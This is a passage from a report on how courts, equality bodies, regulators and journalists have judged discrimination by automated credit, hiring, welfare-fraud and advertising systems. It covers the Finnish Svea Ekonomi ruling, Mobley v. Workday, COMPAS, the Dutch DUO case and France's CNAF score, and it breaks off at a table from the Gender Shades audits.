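Courts, tribunals and equality bodies have ruled against several automated systems, but almost never because a fairness measure exceeded a limit. They have mostly looked at which facts about people a system used or ignored, and whether the firm could explain the result. Lenders and employers can learn from these decisions which design choices to avoid, but they learn much less about how large a gap between groups is allowed.

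### How a discrimination case runs

Under the EU's equality directives, the claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The firm must then prove that it did not discriminate or, in a case of indirect discrimination, that it had an objective justification.

Finland's Supreme Court followed this sequence in a 2018 hiring case. A woman had applied to a company that needed workers, and she gave clear evidence that it had treated her less favourably than others. The court presumed that the reason was her health. According to a summary published by the CJEU (2019), an employer may in principle choose the most suitable applicant, but this company had to show that only objective, non-discriminatory factors explained its choice.

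Statistics can also create the presumption. In *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, a 1995 case about piecework pay, the Court of Justice considered two jobs of equal value, one done almost only by women and the other mostly by men. If "significant statistics" show an "appreciable difference" in pay between them, the employer must justify it. As in the case law on indirect discrimination, the Court set no number for either phrase.

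The woman the bank refused could point to the ten-point gap in its approval rates. If the judge considers the gap large enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, the bank has to explain it. If it is still unclear at the end of the trial whether differences in repayment account for the gap, the bank loses, because it bears the burden of proof. If the judge considers the gap too small, the bank wins without explaining anything. The lack of a fixed threshold therefore affects who has to prove the case as well as what counts as discrimination.

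US law on disparate impact in employment divides the burden of proof differently from EU law. The claimant identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact, and the employer must then prove business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative with less impact. An American claimant therefore has to find the alternative herself, whereas an EU firm has to show that its own model was necessary, which gives it more reason to keep records of the versions it tested and rejected.

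### When nobody can see how a decision came about

A claimant can rarely explain how a scoring system reached its result. The EU Court dealt with a similar problem in the 1989 *Danfoss* case. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid individual supplements for mobility, training and length of service. A trade union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average, but it could not show why, because employees could not see how the company calculated the supplements.

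The Court ruled that an employer whose pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" must prove that it does not discriminate, once a woman shows that women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees. Requiring more evidence from her would have left her without effective protection, according to Úřad vlády ČR's *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a case summary from the Czech government office.

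The Court then examined each supplement. If "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work, the employer could not justify a supplement that systematically favoured men, since the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. If it meant adapting to variable hours and workplaces, the employer could justify the supplement by showing that this adaptability mattered for the employee's specific tasks. The employer could justify a training supplement in the same way. Length of service needed no special justification, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better.

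A bank that cannot explain why its model refuses people is in a position similar to Danfoss's. On the same reasoning, the rejected woman would need only the average approval rates, and the bank would have to defend each factor that works against women, such as part-time work. But the analogy is imperfect because Danfoss's employees belonged to a union that could compare their pay, while a rejected borrower usually doesn't know how many other women the bank refused.

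The Court gave such claimants limited help in *Meister* (2012). An employer had rejected an engineer twice and would not tell her whether it had hired somebody else. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national judge could count a complete refusal to provide any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A firm that tells complainants nothing therefore takes a legal risk.

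The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied the shifting burden of proof to exam software. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, took exams at home under the supervision of Proctorio, a program that detects faces through the webcam. The program repeatedly failed to find her face, so she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Institute presumed discrimination, based on her experience and on research showing that face detection often works less well for darker skin. The university then had to rebut that presumption.

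In 2023 the university used log data from the exams to satisfy the Institute that the software had not put the student at a disadvantage because of her skin colour. The Institute still criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The decision rested on a comparison of her log-ins with those of her fellow students, not on a general test of the software's accuracy. Without those logs, the university would probably have lost.

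### Lending and housing

The most detailed European decision on a credit score comes from Finland. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area who was trying to buy building materials online. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated decisions, reports that he had no record of missed payments and that the company did not look at his income. A scoring service had rated him on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. It gave fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men received fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

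The country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year, failed to reconcile the two sides and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal compared the man with imaginary applicants who differed from him in one respect, and found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It found multiple discrimination in a decision that EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates to 21 March 2018. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, which the company would owe only if it continued. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but did not file one.

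The tribunal accepted that lenders want to make a profit and that the law requires them to assess creditworthiness. It objected to the means. A lender has to assess the applicant's own finances and credit behaviour and may not decide solely on the basis of how other people have behaved. The tribunal considered each factor separately:

| Factor | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Sex | Never allowed |
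| Mother tongue | Not allowed, because it separates people along ethnic lines without a compelling reason |
| Place of residence | Not allowed here, because the lender had no evidence that it showed whether an individual could repay |
| Age | Possibly acceptable for young people with little credit history |
| Income, spending, debts, assets, employment, type of contract | Relevant to the assessment |

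The points reflected how often each group had bad credit records, so the score may have been quite accurate for groups. That accuracy did not make the score lawful, just as accurate statistics did not justify the insurers' exemption in *Test-Achats*. A lender that uses sex to make its score equally reliable for men and women could therefore satisfy predictive parity and still lose a discrimination case.

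The bank in the running example scores applicants on their income, debts and repayment history, all of which the tribunal considered relevant. The bank might also defend its rule on part-time work by citing the tribunal's reference to the type of contract. But nobody in the Finnish case had argued that a permitted factor put women at a disadvantage, so the decision gives the bank clear guidance on inputs but almost none on its ten-point gap.

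According to a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, believed other lenders used similar scores and expected them to review their methods. Svea Ekonomi agreed that the decision affected the whole industry, but argued that no outside body should define a lender's criteria. The data protection ombudsman later ordered the company to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the man who complained.

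In October 2020 FIN-FSA (2020), Finland's financial supervisor, recommended that all banks granting consumer credit consider the tribunal's interpretations. The supervisor accepted statistical methods as a supplement to verified information about a customer's finances. It also reminded banks that they remain responsible for discrimination even when they buy the score from someone else. One man's complaint took five years to lead to this guidance, which is a recommendation and applies only in Finland.

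In July 2025 the US student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement over a similar shortcut. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had considered the average default rate at an applicant's college, which, like a mother tongue, describes other people's behaviour. She also alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest agreed to test and document its models in future. The case also shows that lenders cannot rely on the federal retreat from disparate impact, since a state reached this settlement three months after President Trump's executive order.

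In housing, the main example is SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for American landlords. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued after a landlord rejected her because of her score. The plaintiffs argued that the score counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored housing vouchers, which use public money to pay much of a tenant's rent. They said this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to use vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the judge let the main claims proceed.

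The case ended in November 2024, when the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers in the way the plaintiffs had challenged unless independent experts had validated the score. The case is a warning to other providers that a model can be discriminatory because it leaves out a fact that would have helped one group, even if every fact it does use is relevant.

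### Work

In December 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking couriers in Italy was indirectly discriminatory. Higher-ranked couriers could book the best shifts first. Couriers who missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead lost points, whatever the reason. Three trade unions argued that this penalised people who joined a strike. The court awarded the unions €50,000.

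Deliveroo had stopped using this ranking before the court ruled on it. The court did not need statistics on how many strikers had lost their place, because indirect discrimination also covers rules that would put a group at a disadvantage, and a rule that treats a strike like any other absence plainly can do so. A claimant can therefore avoid the disputes over thresholds, at least if she knows the rule. Software that marks job applicants down for career breaks has a similar weakness, because it does not distinguish parental leave or illness from other gaps.

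The largest pending case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 over its recruitment software. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected each time, sometimes within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

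Workday is a provider in the AI Act's terms, so the central question is whether someone who never dealt with it as an employer can sue it. Judge Rita Lin found no support for calling Workday an employment agency. She accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers because they had plausibly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claim.

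In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at this stage as a "low bar". According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, the judge reasoned that these applicants could all use the same evidence to establish whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded Mobley's allegation that, in many cases, applicants can advance only if they get past Workday's screening.

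In June 2026, according to The American Bazaar, Judge Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens people out using "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.

Courts disagree about whether the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants, as well as employees, against disparate impact. Workday argues that it protects only employees, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts agree with Workday, but a 2017 decision of the California court held that applicants are protected too. An employer with offices in Chicago and San Francisco could face different rules for the same software.

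The parties are now arguing about whether the case can go ahead for large groups. The plaintiffs asked for this on 14 September 2026, and Workday opposed it on 10 November. It also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Its main points, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them, are these:

- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them.
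- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people at all.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from almost 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday handed over contain no ages.

The third point is the most damaging if it holds, because it suggests that these applicants would have done no better without the software. But it rests on the plaintiffs' own reports, and most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs say that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that customers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. To detect an effect, someone would have to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features. No one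 can make that comparison because the ages are missing, much as missing data on race made New York's audits unreliable.

The hearing is on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet compared selection rates. Providers can already conclude that arguing that their customers make the decisions may not help them in the United States, but they cannot learn what ratio of selection rates between older and younger applicants would be acceptable.

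### Dating and job advertising

Two opinions of the Dutch Institute concern systems that distribute opportunities without formally rejecting anyone. In its opinion on the dating app Breeze, the Institute compared how often the app recommended users from different groups.

In February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex in how it showed job advertisements on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements without asking Facebook to prefer either sex, but Facebook's system showed some of them almost exclusively to men or almost exclusively to women. More than nine in ten of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women. Meta did not persuade the Institute that the practice was justified.

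Of these decisions, the Meta case comes closest to applying demographic parity, because the Institute looked at the share of men and women who saw each advertisement. But a split of more than nine to one would fail nearly any measure of fairness, so an advertising platform that shows a vacancy to 60% women and 40% men cannot tell from the case whether it needs to act. Neither opinion is legally binding, although a court may take them into account.

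Breeze and Meta both used systems that learned from users' past behavior. Their cases suggest that a company cannot defend a skewed result by saying its software merely reflects people's preferences.

### What the EU Court has decided about credit scores

Two Court of Justice judgments on credit scoring concern data protection rather than discrimination. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is explicit consent, but the firm must then let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

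In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a loan because of a score from a German credit agency. It was unclear whether anyone had made an automated decision, since the agency calculated the score and the lender decided on the loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that calculates scores for banks therefore cannot avoid the article by leaving the lending decision to the banks. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, calls the judgment a landmark.

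*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. A telephone company had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the information she received showed a very good credit standing. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet wants to protect a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

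If the bank tells the rejected woman that she scored 585 points, that the cut-off is 600 and that she would have scored 610 with a full-time job, she knows which factor decided her case. This information, combined with public statistics showing that more women than men work part-time, might be enough to shift the burden of proof. Xenidis similarly expects the right to help people compare themselves with others, which is essential in a discrimination case and very hard when an algorithm makes the decision.

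The two judgments settle much of what a lender must tell an applicant, but neither concerned differences between groups. The bank could explain every refusal perfectly and still approve twice as many men as women. The Court did not have to decide whether to measure fairness by approval rates, error rates or predictive parity, or how large a difference in any of them the law allows.

### The powers of authorities under the AI Act

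Once the high-risk duties apply, market surveillance authorities will be able to examine a system without waiting for someone to sue. They can obtain documentation and data, evaluate a system that may endanger fundamental rights, and order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. The Commission's AI Office has similar powers over some systems built on general-purpose models.

Under Article 82, an authority can require changes to a system that complies with the Act if the system still presents a risk to fundamental rights. The authority must first consult the bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. A provider that has followed every harmonised standard could therefore still receive an order to reduce a gap between men and women. The Act does not specify how large the gap must be before an authority can act.

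Article 77 gives equality bodies and similar institutions their own powers, provided that their government has put them on a list. Equinet's guide, which Brent Mittelstadt wrote in 2024, describes two:

- They can obtain any documentation that firms create or keep under the Act, if they need it for their work.
- If the documentation is not sufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested, and they can take part in the evaluation.

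The right to testing matters because a provider chooses its own fairness measure and may report only the most favourable one. If the lender's supplier has documented only that refusals are equally reliable in groups A and B, an equality body could also ask for a test of wrongful refusals, which would reveal the large gap between the groups.

The equality body would then have to decide whether the difference is unlawful. The open challenges Mittelstadt lists include ambiguous thresholds, the use of statistical evidence in legal cases, missing data and the poor match between fairness measures and legal concepts, all of which also trouble firms. He also considers providers' self-assessment weaker than an outside check, which makes it more important for equality bodies to use their powers.

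Courts and regulators had little to work with in 2026. Providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems do not have to produce the documentation until December 2027, so an equality body that asks for it now may find that it does not exist. Governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would organise the tests. Two directives required member states to strengthen their equality bodies by June 2026 so that they would have enough staff and technical resources to assess automated systems. Even a well-resourced body will need time to produce enough decisions for firms to learn from.

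### How much guidance do the decisions give?

The decisions are few, and several have little legal force. The settlements with Earnest and SafeRent bind only the companies that signed them, and no judge ruled on whether the models were unlawful. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not binding. The Finnish tribunal's decision is final, but it concerned one lender, and a court in Spain or Poland need not follow it. Judge Lin has so far decided only whether claims may proceed.

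Differences in national law also limit what a firm can infer from a decision abroad. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act covers age, language and "other personal characteristics" in banking services. The EU's equality directives prohibit age discrimination only in employment. So a score that uses age could be unlawful in Finland but acceptable under the equality law of a member state that goes no further than the directives. A bank that operates in both countries would have to follow the stricter law or maintain two models.

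Software also changes faster than cases progress. The Finnish tribunal ruled two years and eight months after the refusal of credit. A provider that retrains its model every year will have released four new versions by the next hearing in *Mobley*. A ruling that one version had an unacceptable gap would not show whether its successor has one, though a ruling that condemns a specific factor, such as mother tongue, remains useful after the model changes.

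Some patterns have nevertheless begun to appear for particular uses. Lending and housing systems have run into trouble for judging people by the behaviour of others or ignoring evidence in their favour. Employment systems have done so for treating all absences or gaps in work alike, whatever their cause, and American courts may hold the software supplier responsible. Platforms that distribute advertisements or introductions have had to answer for the results even though they had not told the system to prefer anyone.

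In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening airline passengers for terrorist threats, the EU Court barred systems that change their own criteria through machine learning. It also prohibited criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions.

These patterns rest on one or two cases each, and in most of those cases the fault was easy to recognise once uncovered. Claimants and authorities tend to pursue glaring examples first, so the published decisions are least useful to firms that have removed the obvious problems but still have a moderate gap between groups. In none of these cases did the court or regulator have to choose between equal error rates and predictive parity.

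The French case against the family benefits agency CNAF could reach the Court of Justice. The agency uses a risk score to decide which recipients to investigate for fraud, and 15 organisations have challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that the score disadvantages women and people living in poverty, among others, and want the judges to refer questions to the Court of Justice. Xenidis recommends following the case because a referral would allow the Court to consider whether such a score is direct or indirect discrimination.

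## How do journalists and campaign groups shape what counts as adequate?

Journalists and campaign groups cannot decide what is lawful, but a critical investigation can end the use of an AI system before any judge has examined the system. They obtain data that nobody else has examined, choose how to compare groups and publish the differences they find. Complaints, official inquiries and withdrawals often follow, and other organisations see which practices are hard to defend in public.

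### From an article to a withdrawal

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had used machine learning since 2013 to select benefit claims for fraud checks, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. These included claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child.

Reporters from the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, could test the system only because a government inspectorate had earlier requested the same data, according to Computer Weekly. They calculated six fairness measures, including demographic parity, predictive parity and false positive rates. Several academics, including Alexandra Chouldechova, reviewed parts of the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. Lighthouse Reports says the reporters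 found that the system selected too many women, migrants, low earners and people without a degree, and that people in these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to come under suspicion.

The story appeared on 27 November 2024, and Amnesty International (2024) called the same day for the agency to stop using the system. In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry and cited the article as one of its reasons (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the system just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 because there was nothing left to examine (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

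Publicity had helped to end the system within a year, but no authority ever ruled on whether it was lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the system complied with the AI Act. It also expected absence data from employers to serve much of the same purpose. Another agency with a similar system can't learn from this which of the six measures mattered or how large a gap would have been acceptable.

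### COMPAS and the choice of measure

In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

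| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but rated lower risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied in July 2016 by pointing to the last row, which showed that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. It argued that the tool therefore satisfied predictive parity and that the reporters had ignored the difference in base rates. Both sides' figures were correct. When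 base rates differ between two groups, a score that is equally reliable for both will usually have unequal error rates.

The reporters also mistakenly applied the two-year limit only to people who did not reoffend, as the economist Matias Barenstein showed in 2019. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting this hardly changed the error rates, so the main finding held, but the predictive values in the last row had been too high because they depend on the reoffending rate. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data and code, while Northpointe had not published its formula.

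In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis, who argued that he could not challenge a sentence based partly on a secret formula. The court cited ProPublica's analysis but let judges keep using COMPAS, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It required reports containing the score to carry written warnings, including one that some studies had questioned whether such tools overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

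Lawmakers elsewhere did not abandon such tools either. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments. Many civil rights groups objected that the assessments were biased, but it was voters who stopped the law, in a 2020 referendum after a campaign financed largely by the bail industry.

ProPublica's investigation had more effect on research than on law. Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group both wrote their impossibility results in response to the dispute that followed. The investigation led many people to ask about error rates, but no court or legislature adopted equal error rates as the test for these tools.

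### How Amnesty turned a scandal into demands

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a self-learning algorithm to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. Deman recounts that it treated nationality as a risk factor and gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and made them repay large sums. Parents could not find out why the authorities had singled them out, and some divorced or lost custody of their children. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story for years, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

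Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines* nine months later. By then almost everybody agreed that the families had suffered an injustice. Amnesty argued that the selection itself had been unlawful, because nationality had served as a sign of likely fraud, and it turned this argument into rules for future systems. It demanded:

- a ban on using nationality and ethnicity to score people's risk of crime or fraud
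- a compulsory human rights assessment before and during the use of such systems
- an end to opaque and self-learning systems in decisions with serious effects on people
- effective supervision and compensation for those harmed.

The AI Act contains a weaker version of the second demand. Campaign groups pressed for a fundamental rights assessment during negotiations, and Article 27 now requires one from some deployers, although they don't have to wait for approval. Lawmakers did not adopt the third demand and allowed high-risk systems to keep learning after release, as long as the provider controls feedback loops.

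Amnesty's first demand is a fixed rule that firms can easily follow, because a developer can check whether a model uses nationality as an input. But the rule would not have exposed a system that reached similar results through neutral factors, and the next Dutch scandal involved such a system.

### The student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents. To choose whom to check for fraud, it used a profile that gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. Van Bekkum's example of seemingly neutral factors comes from this profile.

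In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS, the investigative platform Investico and other Dutch media reported that nearly all the accused students whose lawyers they had interviewed had a migration background. This was weak statistical evidence, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from other accused students, and the reporters could not compare them with everybody who received the grant. But after the childcare affair a Dutch minister could hardly ignore it, and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the profile and ordered an investigation.

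The accountancy firm PwC then examined the checks, and in March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination. The non-profit Algorithm Audit confirmed the pattern with figures from the national statistics office, which could link the students to their origins without giving DUO any data on individuals. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the profile was discriminatory and unlawful because DUO had no adequate justification for its criteria. By the authority's count, DUO had checked 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, partly on the basis of the scores.

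The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, an average of about €6,000 each. It accepted that the unlawful selection had also tainted the evidence from the checks, so even accurate findings of fraud could no longer support a fine. A finding of unlawful selection is therefore expensive for any body that uses a similar profile.

Of these cases, DUO gives the clearest guidance. Officials examined a specific system, named the legal wrong and explained that the justification was missing. They did not need to set a limit on the gap, because DUO had never properly tested whether its criteria worked. An organisation that has tested its criteria therefore cannot learn from this case how large a gap it may leave.

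### Amsterdam's attempt to be fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a system meant to identify welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. The city's developers used 15 facts about each applicant and left out sex, nationality and postcode. They chose an explainable type of model, consulted outside experts and spent about half a million euros. They aimed to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

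The first version failed the city's own test because it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, as the bank's supplier did in the earlier example, and the gap largely disappeared on past cases. In 2023 the city tried the model on new applications, alongside its ordinary process.

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reported in June 2025 that the model flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, summarizing the project, says the remaining biases led the city to scrap the system. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, made that decision in November 2023, before the story came out.

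No authority had judged the system unlawful. The city's pilot shows that a correction that works on historical data can fail in use, which is a problem for any provider that tests only before the sale. One pilot cannot prove that a fair fraud model is impossible, though, because the new applicants may have differed from the people in the old records. Even a fair model has little value if it is barely better than caseworkers.

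The computer scientist Hilde Weerts, who co-wrote the paper on positive action discussed earlier, doubts that developers can prevent discrimination entirely, because people can establish it only after it has happened. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says that whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all is a difficult question. She would rather address the causes of discrimination than "apply some optimization on top".

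### The French case

In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net did most of the technical work itself. It obtained the code of older versions of the risk score used by the family benefits agency, CNAF, and published its analysis in November 2023. A few months later, the member of parliament Catherine Couturier asked the government about the score. Couturier writes in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF* that the model gives each fact about a household a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds these up and converts the total into a risk between 0 and 1.

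Anyone who has the coefficients can see which facts count against people. In a model of this type, the exponential of a coefficient is its odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a problem. The coefficient raises the score if this ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. The highest coefficient, 0.89, gives an odds ratio of e^0.89, or about 2.4, so a household whose risk would otherwise be 5% has a risk of about 11%.

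This figure became central to a legal argument. Fifteen organisations asked CNAF to abandon the system, and when it did not reply, they went to the Conseil d'État in October 2024. In *Mémoire en observations*, their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), argues that using a protected characteristic with an odds ratio above 1 is direct discrimination, because it makes an inspection more likely. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs accept this use because they think it disadvantages nobody, but say it does not justify using the facts to choose whom to inspect.

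To argue indirect discrimination, the plaintiffs rely on CNAF's own figures. The agency's statisticians compared the households with the top 5% of scores in 2024 with all recipients, and found that people on several benefits for poor or single-parent households were over-represented. CNAF says the study is not reliable enough for this purpose. The plaintiffs reply that it covers every recipient, so there is no sampling error. They add that the score led to 254,158 inspections in 2021 among 13.66 million households (1.9%), so nearly all of these inspections must fall within the top 5%. This inference is reasonable, but the over-representation among people who were actually inspected could be larger or smaller than in the top 5%.

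Minutes of the agency's ethics committee provide a better comparison. Single-parent families accounted for 27% of large, long-lasting overpayments but 49% of the top 1% of scores under the model introduced in 2018 (Cnaf, 2025). Inspectors checked almost everyone in that top 1%. If these families scored high only because they accounted for more of these overpayments, their share of the top scores should have been closer to 27%. CNAF could answer that a model ranks highest the cases it can predict best, and that single parents' overpayments may be easier to predict. A judge would then have to decide whether that justifies inspecting them more.

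CNAF admits that its method tends to select poorer households, although it selects fewer of those with no income at all. In its defence, it also argues that random checks or checks of the largest payments would put pressure on other groups. The plaintiffs treat the admission as proof that the system discriminates against the economically vulnerable. French law protects that group but the EU's equality directives do not, so a ruling on this point would do little to help firms outside France.

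By January 2026 ten more organisations had joined the case, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, had supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court in October 2025. The written stage was due to close at the end of January, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring.

CNAF had meanwhile replaced the model. It published the new version's code on 15 January 2026, though it had previously refused to release any code in use. The plaintiffs still lacked the code for the version they had first challenged, so as a last resort they asked the judges to end the system because of the new model.

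### What outsiders choose and what they can reach

Reporters choose a fairness measure as freely as providers do. ProPublica could have led with predictive parity, but the story would have been much less striking. Journalists have a reason to prefer the measure that shows the largest gap, since a system that passes every test rarely makes the news. Firms can therefore expect critics to use the comparison least favourable to them. The Swedish reporters reduced the risk of selective reporting by calculating six measures and publishing their code and data.

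Journalists and campaign groups mostly target public bodies, partly because laws on access to documents apply to them and usually not to private firms. Even the records on COMPAS, a commercial product, came from a sheriff's office. Lacking such access to private credit scores, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation asked Germans in 2018 to donate copies of their SCHUFA credit reports. More than 2,000 reports reached journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk, who found that some people had poor scores despite having no negative entries. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and the reports did not show who later repaid, so nobody could calculate error rates.

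Advertising platforms are easier to test from outside because anyone can buy an advertisement. The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook this way, and its complaint led to the Dutch Institute's decision against Meta. Kumararajah reports in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that the French equality body also found indirect sex discrimination in the way Facebook distributes job advertisements. Outsiders can test an employer's shortlisting software only by sending it large numbers of invented applications.

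Even public bodies often resist disclosing how their systems work. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes two years of trying to get the training data, model and code of one city's welfare system. A Swedish agency argued that disclosing details of its system would help people avoid detection. GIJN reports that when Amnesty studied Denmark's welfare system, the private contractor NNIT cited its duty of confidentiality and did not say whether it had checked the project for human rights risks.

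Unlike other agencies, Amsterdam immediately released everything the reporters asked for, according to Lighthouse Reports. The reporters then published a detailed account of the city's failure. They treated Amsterdam more kindly than they treated other agencies, but its experience still gives cautious officials a reason to disclose as little as possible.

These objections would carry more weight if somebody else were testing these systems and publishing the results. Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. CNAF's statisticians produced their study of the top scores only after the campaign had begun. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions tested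 the system it uses to select benefit payments for fraud checks and found significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. The public learned of this only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request, Computer Weekly reports.

The AI Act will give authorities, but not journalists, access to providers' test files, though campaigners can ask an equality body to use its right to see them.

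### Do outside audits change what firms do?

The best-known evidence comes from two audits of face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament, and all three products made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three products and added products from two companies that the first audit had not named.

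| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors, August 2018 |
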